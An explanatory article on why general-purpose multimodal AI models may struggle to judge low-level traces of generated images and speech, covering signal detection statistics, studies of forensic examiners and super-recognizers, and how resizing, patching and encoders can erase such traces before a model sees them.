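# Why general-purpose AI models may be poor judges of low-level artifacts they cannot perceive

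## What is a low-level artifact, and how is a judge's ability to detect one measured?

A low-level artifact is a trace in a signal that does not change what the content depicts or says. The signal may be the pixels of an image, the waveform of a recording or the word statistics of a text. Generators, the AI systems that produce synthetic images, video, voices and text, often leave such traces. Forensic analysts and specialized programs used to do the work of finding them. More recently, researchers have begun to try general-purpose models, which are large models trained on broad data that people can prompt to do many tasks without training them for each one. Such a model may miss a fake because it cannot perceive the trace, or it may perceive the trace and still answer "real". Distinguishing these two failures requires careful definitions and some elementary statistics.

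In the talk *How To Spot Fake AI Photos* (2025), the digital-forensics researcher Hany Farid examines a plausible, grainy AI-generated picture of four soldiers tied up in a basement. He extracts its noise residual, the fine grain that remains once the visible content is removed. The residual of a generated picture looks much like that of a photograph to the eye. The difference appears under a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into regular waves and shows how strong each one is. Generated pictures, including this one, show a star-like pattern in the transform. The residuals differ because a camera turns light on a sensor into numbers, whereas the generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

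PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) reports that the soldiers' picture also lacks a coherent vanishing point and has shadows that break the laws of physics. These are errors in the scene, and a patient viewer could find them with a ruler.

Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, made copies of real photographs that show the same scene by passing the photographs through the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Most current generators work on a compressed code and use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into such a code and rebuilds the pixels from it, to produce the final picture. Each copy looks identical to its original, yet small classifiers trained on such copies flagged 98% of them when they used the middle layers of a vision model, DINOv3, and 50% when they used its last layer. Classifiers trained on ordinary generated images flagged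 15–25% of the copies. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) also reports that copies do not differ from the photographs in content but have high-frequency features that match the generator's.

### Flaws in the scene, traces in the signal

A hand with six fingers and a shop sign in garbled letters both have semantic flaws. The annotators' guide in *SalArt-VQA* (2026) lists extra or missing fingers, toes and wheels, impossible reflections, and malformed or unreadable text, all of which a person can find by knowing what hands, mirrors and words are like. How often such flaws occur depends on the generator. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) inspected 100 synthetic faces from each of five generators. They found abnormal teeth in faces from all three older systems, which were generative adversarial networks (GANs), but in none from Stable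 Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. However, more than half of the Stable Diffusion faces had overly smooth skin.

Whether people can see a flaw is a poor test of whether it is a low-level artifact. Faces generated by StyleGAN3, a GAN, often have tiny oval or diamond-shaped textures in the skin that are hard to see at normal size but obvious under magnification. These textures are low-level artifacts because they don't change the person or expression depicted.

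In images, such traces tend to come from the generator's arithmetic. GANs enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which can leave a periodic pattern. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) explains that this pattern appears as spikes or a checkerboard in the frequency spectrum. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, describe a trace that recurs across several families of generator. In a photograph, the power S at spatial frequency ρ falls roughly as a power law, S(ρ) ∝ ρ^(−α), up to the finest detail the image can hold. In generated images, the power falls in the same way but then rises at the very highest frequencies.

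Their explanation is that the nonlinear functions between a network's layers add high frequencies. A linear filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already in its input, but a nonlinear function can create new ones. For example, squaring the wave cos x gives ½ + ½ cos 2x, which oscillates twice as fast. Over many such layers, energy accumulates at the top of the spectrum. When Li and colleagues removed the nonlinear functions from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the high-frequency upturn almost disappeared. Cameras also apply nonlinear corrections, but without the long chain of learned filters in between.

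Generated speech can also contain low-level artifacts. Many speech generators first predict a spectrogram, a chart of the energy at each frequency over time, and then use a component called a vocoder to turn it into a waveform. The spectrogram omits fine timing information, so the vocoder has to fill it in, which can leave faint regularities in the audio without changing any words. Text is a less clear case because each token (a word or piece of a word) also carries meaning. Still, a language model picks tokens from learned probabilities, and over a passage the resulting frequencies can differ from a human writer's. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), simple classifiers that used only short runs of words separated AI-written from human-written German texts well.

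None of these traces proves that an image was generated. *Mi-Ripple* (2026) scored images for suspicious periodic patterns and found a median of 1.73 for photographs and medians between 4.13 and 4.61 for three sources of generated images. However, one real photograph scored 3.12 because of its JPEG compression and the repeated structures in the scene. Generated images can also be missed, since compression, blurring and resizing weaken or erase the traces of a generator.

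### Judges, monitors and detectors

In this field, a judge is any person or system that assigns an item to a class, here "real" or "fake". A monitor is a system that reviews content or a model's behavior and flags what needs attention, so every monitor contains a judge. A specialized detector, such as one of Pandey's classifiers, is a model or statistic built or trained to find one kind of artifact.

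The general-purpose models that people now use as judges of pictures and sound are multimodal models, which are language models that also take images, video or audio as input. An encoder first turns the image or sound into numerical features, and the language model works only from those features, never from the raw pixels. Such a model can be used zero-shot, meaning that it is given only the item and a question, with no training examples for the task. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested four multimodal models this way in *Can You Trust What You See?*. They gave each model one photograph at a time, of the sort that people submit in consumer disputes, and asked for a verdict of real, synthetic or unsure, a confidence from 1 to 7 and a short reason. There is practical demand for such judgments, and the paper cites reports of customers who claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten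 or damaged goods that the platforms could not tell from real ones.

*Learning to Falsify* (2026) divides methods for detecting generated images into those that model low-level artifacts and those that assess whether the picture makes sense. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images*, put multimodal models in the second group and argue that they lack the fine-grained sensitivity to notice subtle traces. Their evidence is that the models they tested, from Alibaba's Qwen-VL series, were generally less accurate than specialized detectors on a benchmark where such traces matter most. They may well be right about sensitivity, but accuracy cannot establish it, because accuracy depends on both how well a judge separates real images from generated ones and how willing it is to say "fake".

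### From hits and false alarms to d′

A judge's yes-or-no verdict on an item of known origin has four possible outcomes. Flagging a fake is a hit, and passing one is a miss. Flagging a genuine item is a false alarm, and passing one is a correct rejection. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of fakes flagged. Specificity is the share of genuine items passed, or one minus the false-alarm rate.

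Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the least informative summary. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, illustrate this with a disease that 1% of people have. A doctor who declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate but has diagnosed no one. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would give the same doctor 50%, which is chance. The hit rate alone is also not enough, because it leaves out false matches. In an experiment by Robson and colleagues, fingerprint examiners recognized 77% of matching pairs and novices 70%, but the examiners wrongly declared a match on 12% of the non-matching pairs and the novices on 52%.

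Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this purpose, supposes that each item produces some amount of evidence for "fake" in the judge. Fakes produce more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The judge sets a threshold and flags whatever lies above it. Two numbers then describe the judge:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first number, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and zero means that the judge cannot separate the classes at all. The second, c, is the criterion, which is the position of the threshold. When the task is to detect fakes, a positive c means a lean toward "real" and a negative c means a lean toward "fake", the convention in *Generative AI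 Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity", which is confusing because the hit rate has the same name.

Some judges return a graded score instead of a verdict, so their hit rate can be plotted against their false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, called the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and anything lower means the judge tends to score genuine items higher than fakes. The equal error rate, common in speech research, is the error rate at the threshold where the judge's miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, so lower is better. Neither measure can be calculated for a multimodal model that answers only "real" or "fake", so Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with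 the model's stated confidence into a single score.

### Two judges

Suppose Judge A flags 32% of fakes and 1% of genuine photographs, while Judge B flags 65% and 36%. These figures are invented but close to what Tan and colleagues measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and for lay people. For A, z(0.32) is −0.47 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d′ = −0.47 + 2.33 = 1.86. For B, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.36) is −0.36, so d′ is 0.74.

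| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (hit rate) | 32% | 65% |
| Specificity | 99% | 64% |
| Balanced accuracy | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| d′ | 1.86 | 0.74 |
| Criterion c | 1.40 | −0.01 |
| AUROC implied by d′ | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Equal error rate implied by d′ | 17.6% | 35.5% |

A separates real items from fakes far better than B, but it misses about two fakes in three because its threshold for labeling something fake is very high. Its hit rate is therefore lower than B's, and the two have similar balanced accuracy. If A's threshold were lowered until it raised as many false alarms as B, it would catch about 93% of fakes, compared with B's 65%. B would catch only about 6% at A's false-alarm rate of 1%. A high miss rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a judge can't perceive the artifact.

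The calculation assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, and it extrapolates from a single threshold far out in the tail. With 200 genuine photographs, A's 1% false-alarm rate is two false alarms, and four would lower its d′ to 1.59. Zero false alarms would make d′ infinite, so researchers apply a correction, such as the one in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. The corrected value then depends on the number of genuine photographs. At A's hit rate, zero false alarms in 200 photographs gives a d′ of about 2.3, and zero in 20 gives about 1.5.

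Tests that mix fakes from several generators pose a more serious problem. If all the fakes that A caught came from one generator with obvious flaws, A might be unable to tell the other generators' fakes from real samples at any threshold. Only a separate d′ or AUROC for each generator can rule that out.

### Inability and caution

A simple test cannot distinguish a model that cannot perceive an artifact from one that perceives it but does not report it, because both miss fakes. Wu and colleagues blame weak perception, while Tan and colleagues, whose four models missed 56% of the fakes on average, blame a cautious decision rule. A cautious judge may need only a different threshold, but a judge that cannot perceive the artifact needs different inputs, further training or replacement. Models do not always err toward caution, however. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults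 at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports criteria from −1.10 to +1.45 among 19 models, compared with values near zero for people of every age group.

A model can perceive something and fail to report it for reasons other than caution. Laubrock separates two stages. The model first encodes a text's cues in its internal features, then turns those features into an answer. The second stage can go wrong even when the threshold is in the right place. A bias toward answering "human" shifts the threshold equally for all texts, so it cannot make human texts look more machine-written than the machine-written ones. If a model's scores reliably rank the two classes in reverse, with an AUROC well below 0.5, then its answers depend on something that distinguishes the classes, but in the wrong direction.

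A d′ near zero is harder to interpret. The model's answers carry no information about the artifact, but its internal features still might. To check, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on those features. If the probe separates real from fake where the answers do not, the difference is a readout gap. If the probe also fails, inability to perceive the artifact becomes the more likely explanation, although a linear probe can miss information that the features encode nonlinearly.

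## What has research on forensic experts shown about the limits of perception?

Forensic examiners, like models, can fail through weak perception or through a poor decision. Psychologists have measured examiners' performance for years, often with the statistics described above. Most of their experiments use comparison tasks, in which an examiner decides whether two fingerprints, faces or cartridge cases come from the same source. Labeling a single picture real or fake is a different task, but it also depends on fine details that untrained people tend to overlook.

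### Fingerprint examiners against novices

For their fingerprint experiment, Robson and colleagues recruited 44 qualified examiners who work on court cases and 44 novices of matching age, gender and education. Each person judged 24 pairs of prints from real case files, which the researchers had selected because they were very hard to tell apart. Participants rated each pair from 1 ("sure different") to 12 ("sure same") and received no feedback. Each novice saw the same pairs as one of the examiners, so neither group had an easier set.

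Pooling the trials within each group gives a d′ of about 1.9 for the examiners and 0.5 for the novices. The examiners leaned toward "different" (criterion c was about +0.2) and the novices toward "same" (about −0.3), which is why the novices' hit rate came so close to the examiners'. When an examiner said "same", the prints matched 86% of the time, compared with 56% for a novice. These are not error rates for casework, since the examiners worked under time limits and without their usual tools.

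The same paper gives advice on designing such tests, drawn largely from simulations of poor designs. Researchers need material whose source they know, because in casework nobody can be certain who left a print. They should use equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so that someone who always gives the same answer can't score well. They also need a control group of novices. Examiners used to score very well on one widely used proficiency test, but people with no fingerprint experience could later be shown to solve many of its cases too.

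The choice of test items can make ineffective training appear to work. Robson and colleagues simulated a training course that had no effect, then included a few easy pairs in the test that followed. Three easy pairs out of 24 produced a statistically significant but false improvement more than half the time. With four easy pairs, the test needed as many as 96 pairs before the false effect usually disappeared. They therefore recommend drawing items at random for each participant, or giving matched participants the same items, and using as many items as is practical.

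Whether experts outperform novices can depend on how "inconclusive" answers are scored. Robson and colleagues discuss a handwriting study in which professional examiners were right on 73% of trials, wrong on 4% and undecided on 23%. Novices were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and undecided on 8%. The professionals were more accurate if undecided answers are left out (95% to 87%), but the novices gave more correct answers across all trials. Robson and colleagues suggest asking for a forced choice about the source and, separately, whether the evidence is good enough to decide. Tan and colleagues' test of multimodal models has the same scoring problem because it allowed the answer "unsure".

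### Why examiners need testing like instruments

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice argued that the scientific standards for validating measurements did not apply to forensic examiners who compare patterns, because they "visually analyze" the patterns and do not measure anything. Albright (2021), in *The US Department of Justice stumbles on visual perception*, replies that the brain does measure, by forming a value for how similar the two patterns are and comparing it with a criterion. A chromatograph, which identifies chemicals in a sample, works the same way but displays its reading. An examiner's similarity value and criterion are hidden, so a single verdict doesn't show how strong the evidence was or how likely the verdict is to be right. Testing examiners repeatedly on comparisons with known answers can show both.

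An examiner's explanation is a poor measure of what they can perceive, because words are much coarser than perception. Albright notes that most people use "green" for a band of wavelengths about 75 nanometers wide, yet they can easily tell apart two shades within it that differ by only 5 nanometers. He favors measuring discrimination with the two-alternative forced choice, a method from Gustav Fechner, the 19th-century founder of psychophysics. The observer sees two items and must pick one, such as the brighter light, so a general reluctance to say "bright" (or "fake") can't affect the result.

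### How much skill carries over to other tasks

Examiners may outperform novices because they are better at visual comparison in general or because they have practised with one kind of material. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Jack of all trades, master of one*, compared these explanations by giving 85 examiners (13 for faces, 42 for fingerprints and 30 for firearms) and 93 novices the same four tasks. The tasks used faces, fingerprints, cartridge cases, and prints from invented stamping tools that no participant had seen before. Each task had 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs.

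| Task | d′ of specialists | d′ of other examiners | d′ of novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.19 | 1.91 | 1.65 |
| Fingerprints | 2.91 | 1.60 | 0.38 |
| Firearms | 3.39 | 3.16 | 2.31 |
| Invented objects | none | 2.29 (all examiners) | 1.41 |

Specialists always did best in their own field, but examiners from other fields also always beat novices. These other examiners had about half of the specialists' advantage over novices with faces and fingerprints, and almost four-fifths of it with firearms. The benefit of practice is clearest with fingerprints, where the d′ values correspond, with a neutral criterion, to about 93% correct answers for specialists, 79% for other examiners and 58% for novices.

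The examiners reported less motivation than the novices, so their lead does not appear to come from trying harder. It may come from training that transfers or from traits of the people who choose this work, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The statistical evidence that specialists outperformed other examiners was also weak for faces and firearms. The researchers recruited fewer than the 50 examiners per field they had hoped for, so they regrouped the data in a way they had not planned.

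Examiners who performed well in their own field did not necessarily perform well outside it. Across individuals, the correlation between d′ inside and outside an examiner's own field was −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training may have made specialists perform so similarly in their own field that too little variation remained for a correlation to appear.

### What examiners learn to see

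In *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, Robson, Tangen and Searston (2021) looked more closely at what practice changes. They gave 44 fingerprint examiners and 44 matched novices a small circular fragment of a fingerprint, about 1.5% of the print's area, and asked them to find it in the whole print. Some fragments contained features that help identify a finger, such as the print's central core or a delta, where ridges diverge in a Y shape. Others contained smudges or plain ridges. In half of the trials, the researchers had scrambled everything in the print except the fragment.

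The researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score, measured in standard deviations from the average. On the useful fragments, examiners scored 1.04 and novices 0.16. On the less useful ones, the two groups did equally badly. Examiners also did better overall in intact prints, but not in scrambled ones. In scrambled prints, examiners still led on the useful fragments, perhaps because they could hold more of a meaningful fragment in memory, but novices beat them on the less useful ones. These results did not fit the researchers' prediction that examiners would lead only on useful fragments in intact prints.

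In a second experiment, the same people looked for the one difference between two copies of a print. Examiners were better than novices at finding any change in an intact print, whether or not the changed feature was a useful one, but were no better once the prints were scrambled. Their advantage therefore depends on the task as well as the features, although in both experiments it shrank or vanished without the familiar structure. Years of experience did not predict performance in the fragment task.

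Kellman and others attribute such skills to perceptual learning, the changes in how people pick up information as they gain experience. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues, 2014), people discover through practice which features and relationships distinguish the cases they see. Steps that once took effort also become fast and automatic, which frees attention for finding subtler structure, and the cycle repeats.

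Examiners can describe some of what they have learned. Their training gives them names for overall patterns such as loops and whorls, and for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. But their standard procedure has no formal rule for which features to compare or how much agreement is enough. Kellman and colleagues think much of the processing is probably implicit, meaning examiners can't consciously report it. In one experiment they describe, examiners saw a fragment of a print for one second, which is too short to check minutiae one by one, and then had to recognize an altered version of it next to a distractor. They were almost perfect, whereas novices were right 80% of the time.

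### Telling people where to look

Researchers can sometimes identify an expert's unstated rule and teach it. The classic case is sorting day-old chicks by sex, which professionals take years to master. Researchers who interviewed experienced sorters found that they relied mainly on one feature, the shape of a small bead on the chick's genitals. One minute of instruction about this feature improved novices' performance by nearly 40%.

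*Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* (Growns, Towler and colleagues, 2022) recounts that case and tests a method that doesn't rely on experts being aware of what they do. People were taught to look for rare features. Suppose a feature occurs on a share p of all fingers. If it appears in a clear print from a crime scene, it will almost always appear in another clear print of the same finger, but it will appear in a print of someone else's finger only with probability p. Finding it in both prints is therefore about 1/p times as likely if they match as if they don't. A feature on 2% of fingers would multiply the odds of a match by 50, while one on half of all fingers would only double them.

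The training took about five and a half minutes and used examples of rare features, such as enclosures and dots, and common ones, such as simple ridge splits. Three experiments tested it with a total of 551 participants. In the first, trained novices' sensitivity (d′) improved from 0.84 to 1.01, while a control group that took a course on conflict resolution got slightly worse. The second experiment also found a gain. In the third, 52 examiners improved from 3.03 to 3.30, but 52 novices did not improve. When the researchers pooled the novices' results, the evidence still favored a benefit.

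Training about faces alone did not improve anyone's ability to discriminate fingerprints, which also makes it less likely that the examiners improved just by retaking the test. The novices who benefited became about 9% more accurate on non-matching pairs, and the examiners became 4.3% more accurate on matching ones. These are useful gains for such a short lesson, but knowing which features matter took novices only a small part of the way to an examiner's performance.

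Experts' accuracy also depends on what the image contains. Kellman and colleagues had 56 fingerprint examiners judge pairs of prints from a set of 200 pairs, with up to three minutes for each. The examiners were right 91% of the time, missing 14% of matches and declaring 3% of non-matches to be matches. Their errors clustered on particular pairs. No one made an error on 118 of the pairs, while 11 of the 12 examiners who saw one matching pair got it wrong. Measurements of the images, including contrast, the relative area of the two prints and how clearly the ridges' direction showed, predicted reasonably well which pairs would be difficult.

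### Generated faces at the edge of human vision

The research closest to detecting AI images concerns super-recognizers, people who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are also better at telling real faces from ones generated by StyleGAN3. In one task, people saw a single face for up to ten seconds and answered "real" or "not real". In the other, they saw a photograph and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one. Separate groups took the same tests after about five minutes of training, which pointed out rendering errors such as a "middle tooth" or an odd hairline, then gave them practice with feedback.

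| Measure | Super-recognizers | People of typical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Single fakes caught, untrained | 41% | 30–31% |
| Single fakes caught, trained | 64% | 51% |
| d′ for single faces, untrained | 0.02 | −0.49 and −0.47 (two groups) |
| d′ for single faces, trained | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Fake picked from a pair, untrained | 54% | 42% |
| Fake picked from a pair, trained | 64% | 48% |

The negative values mean that untrained people of typical ability called generated faces real more often than they called photographs real. As with an AUROC below 0.5, they picked up some difference but interpreted it the wrong way round. Gray and colleagues connect this with "AI hyperrealism", in which generated faces tend to look more average and familiar than real ones, and people mistake these qualities for signs that a face is real. Super-recognizers didn't make this mistake, but without training they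 did no better than guessing.

Training brought super-recognizers above chance and other people up to chance. It also made both groups more willing to say "not real", which by itself would have raised the number of fakes they caught. But accuracy also rose in the side-by-side task, where this willingness plays no part, so it cannot explain the whole effect. Training helped both groups about equally. If super-recognizers had already been using the rendering errors, training would likely have helped them less, so their advantage probably comes from other cues.

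*Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) shows how the hit rate can mislead. The study tested 184 people on 32 images and trained about half of them midway through. After training, that group caught 79% of fakes, up from 57%, but correctly accepted only 63% of real faces, down from 78%. These averages imply that sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.9 to 1.1, while the criterion moved from +0.3 to −0.2, so much of the apparent improvement was a greater readiness to say "fake". The control group's results barely changed.

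Almost all of the extra fakes that people caught after training came from a GAN. They caught 25% of its faces before training and 63% afterward. For a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise step by step, they caught 89% before training and 95% afterward. The exact percentages for the GAN mean little because people saw only four of its images before training and four after, but the results show why a finding about one generator shouldn't be assumed to apply to all of them.

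Training of this kind depends on errors that people can see. Gray and colleagues cite two earlier studies of morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. Training helped when the morphs had visible flaws, such as blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, the training made no difference. As generators improve, lessons about teeth and hairlines will probably become less useful.

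### How far the comparison with AI models goes

None of these experiments tested an AI model, so they can only suggest what to expect from one. They suggest most clearly that general ability does not replace practice on the right features. Firearms examiners spend their careers comparing fine patterns, but their d′ on fingerprints was 1.34, less than half that of fingerprint examiners. Super-recognizers have outstanding face perception but could not detect generated faces until someone showed them what to look for. A general-purpose model that has learned mainly what pictures depict is in a similar position when it judges traces of how they were made.

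Practice also can't recover information that never reaches the judge. If a photograph and its generated copy produce exactly the same input, whether on a person's retina or in a model's features, any decision rule, however well trained, will label both "fake" equally often. Over many such pairs, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so d′ is zero. The only remedy is to change the input, which forensic analysts do routinely. Farid, for example, used a Fourier transform to turn an inconspicuous pattern in an image's noise into a visible star.

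The comparison between examiners and models is weakest on the input itself. An encoder may discard details that a person could see with a magnifying glass, or keep regularities that no person could see. As Pandey's copies showed, a trace that is invisible to people can be visible to a model. Developers can also retrain an encoder on millions of labeled examples, whereas an examiner works with the same eyes for an entire career.

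The human results also do not imply that an untrained model must fail. Examiners working outside their field kept much of their advantage, and some general-purpose models seem to transfer their skills in a similar way. Kim and colleagues found that the strongest ones are now better than young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits. But an examiner's skill in one field did not predict that person's skill in others. If models are similar, a high score on portraits is weak evidence of how well the same model would judge cloned voices or machine-written text.

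## Where can the signal be lost before the language model receives it?

Software often shrinks an image or recording and cuts it into pieces before a multimodal model's encoder turns it into features. Each of these steps, including the encoding, can erase the difference between a genuine item and a fake. Developers have published enough about their current systems for readers to trace most of this process.

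### From image file to features

Some traces disappear before an image is uploaded to the model, because messaging apps and social networks often recompress pictures as JPEGs. JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of waves, and rounds off the strength of each wave, usually most heavily for the finest ones. *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending images to its Claude models, warns that compression can harm performance, especially after several rounds. Claude models also never receive a file's metadata, which may record the camera or generator that produced the image, and OpenAI reports the same about its own models.

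The next step is resizing, which differs widely between models. The table applies OpenAI's published rules and those in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* to a 12-megapixel phone photograph (4,032 × 3,024 pixels) at default settings, as of December 2026.

| Model | Size after resizing | Pixels kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 | 1,024 × 768 | 6% |
| Claude models before 4.7 | 1,269 × 952 | 10% |
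| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4,032 × 3,024 | 100% |

Shrinking an image removes the finest detail first, because it takes at least two pixels to show one cycle of a wave. An image reduced to a width of 1,024 pixels loses any pattern that repeated more often than about every eight pixels in the original photograph. The upturn that Li and colleagues found at the very top of the spectrum would be among the first traces lost. Tan and colleagues included GPT-5.1 in their tests, so resizing may explain some of the fakes it missed.

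Smaller images lose less detail to shrinking. A 1,024 × 1,024-pixel image, a common size for generators, reaches GPT-6 Astra and all the Claude models in the table at full size, but GPT-5.1 reduces it to 768 × 768. Developers who use Claude can also have the system reject images that it would otherwise shrink.

According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 1,120 tokens (the units that a language model processes) for an image by default and 2,240 at most. They use only 70 for a frame of video, a sixteenth of the default for a still image.

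The software then cuts the image into square patches, and each patch becomes one token. The patches are 28 × 28 pixels for Claude and 32 × 32 for OpenAI's recent models. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026), an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, already trained on images and captions, usually turns the patches into features. A small connector then converts these features into the language model's format.

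CLIP learns from batches of images and their captions. For each image i, training reduces the loss

L = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of image i and those of caption j, and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when an image's features match its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. SigLIP has a similar goal but scores each pair separately as a match or a mismatch.

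A photograph and one of Pandey's autoencoder copies would have the same caption, so detecting the trace would not reduce this loss. Training therefore does little to make the encoder keep the trace, but it does not directly make the encoder remove it. Captions that name a generator may even train the encoder to recognize that generator's output.

The encoder usually processes an image without access to the user's question, so asking the model to look for signs of generation can't change what the encoder extracts. Two recent models, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, have no separate encoder, so in principle the question could guide them from the first layer. Harwath and colleagues tested this by giving both models the same recordings with different instructions, such as to transcribe the speech or identify the emotion. In Gemma-4 12B, the instructions barely changed the audio features through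 the first 12 of its 48 layers, and different captions barely changed the image features, so these early layers work much like an encoder.

### From recording to features

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba's model processes audio. The software first resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements per second, which removes all frequencies above 8,000 Hz. It then computes a spectrogram with 128 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. Finally, the encoder merges neighboring windows until each token covers about 160 milliseconds, most of a typical syllable. In the previous version, each token covered about 80 milliseconds (*Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, 2025).

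The spectrogram is a particular problem for detecting synthetic speech because it omits the fine timing that a vocoder has to fill in. Overlapping windows preserve some of this information indirectly, but the broad frequency bands blur much of the rest.

Gemini models also simplify recordings by merging all channels into one, according to Google's *Audio understanding*. This removes any differences between the left and right channels of a stereo recording. The same page gives a rate of 32 tokens per second of audio, while *Media resolution* gives 25.

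Audio encoders are trained mainly on transcription. Whisper, the encoder in many audio models, was trained on 680,000 hours of speech, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026). Speech recognition made up 90% of the training data for Qwen3-Omni's encoder, and broader audio understanding made up 10%. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio paired with text produced by a speech recognizer.

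A correct transcript stays the same when the speaker, microphone or room changes, or when the voice is synthetic, so training a model on transcription can favor features that ignore these differences. But it does not remove all information other than the words. *Whisper-AuT* cites earlier work that found information about non-speech sounds in Whisper's middle layers.

Developers have begun to broaden these objectives. The encoder in the *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) also learns to recognize speaker attributes, emotions and sound events, but not signs of synthesis. *ThinkOmni* (2026), a forged-audio detector, adds a second acoustic encoder and a spectrogram image.

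### The limit on later reasoning

The rule that no judge can recover information it never receives has an exact mathematical form. Let P be the distribution of genuine items at some point in the pipeline, and Q the distribution of fakes. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

summed over all possible items x. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

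Whatever a judge's reasoning, its verdicts amount to a set A of items that it flags. Its sensitivity is then Q(A) and its specificity 1 − P(A), so its balanced accuracy is

½ [Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ [1 + Q(A) − P(A)].

The best possible judge flags every item that is more common among fakes than among real items. For that set A, Q(A) − P(A) equals TV, so the highest possible balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. When a test has equal numbers of real and fake items, this is also the highest possible ordinary accuracy.

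No processing step can raise this limit. Suppose a step turns each item x into f(x), and a judge flags some of the results. A second judge with the original items could apply f itself, flag the same items, and get the same score. Any score possible after the step was therefore possible before it. This holds however capable the first judge is, unless it gets other evidence about the item, such as the original file.

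In a simple example, images are made of pairs of neighboring pixels. In real images, both pixels in a pair have the same brightness, (a, a). In fakes, one is slightly brighter and the other slightly darker, (a + e, a − e). With a = 120 and e = 1, the real pair is (120, 120) and the fake pair is (121, 119). A judge can tell them apart by checking whether the two numbers are equal, so TV is 1 and the best accuracy is 100%. If software halves the image's width by averaging each pair, each pair becomes a single pixel with brightness 120. If a varies in the same way in real and fake images, TV is then 0 and the best accuracy is 50%.

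Often only part of the signal is lost. If resizing made 80% of the fakes indistinguishable from genuine images and left a clear trace in the rest, TV would be 0.2 and the best balanced accuracy would be 60%. A reversible step, such as the Fourier transform that Farid used, leaves TV unchanged.

Gemma-4 12B has a step that resembles the averaging. Harwath and colleagues explain that the model turns each patch of 48 × 48 pixels into a token with one linear projection, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With three color values per pixel, the projection turns 6,912 numbers into 3,840. Any such projection maps at least 3,072 independent patterns to zero, and adding one of these patterns to a patch does not change its token. Training determines which patterns these are, so they might not include any generator's trace. For audio, the same model turns 640 measurements into 3,840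 numbers, so that projection does not have to lose any information.

The limit is hard to calculate for real images because nobody knows the full distributions P and Q. It also depends on every difference between real and fake items, not just one trace. A picture of a six-fingered hand can remain easy to identify as fake after resizing erases every trace in its finest detail.

### Perception tests with known answers

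To measure how much visual detail models can use, researchers have given them simple images with known answers. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, SalBench. It includes 2,514 artificial images, each a 7 × 7 grid in which one object differs from the others in color, size or orientation. It also has 2,001 photographs, each containing an odd object that may differ in several of seven features. The model has to name the features in which the object differs.

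The tested models date from 2024. GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on the grids and 47.6 on the photographs, while a Claude Sonnet model scored 86.7 and 48.2. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct features that a model names with the share of its answers that are correct. The models may have detected the odd object in the photographs and still scored low, because they also had to decide whether labels such as "pattern", "focus" and "location" applied.

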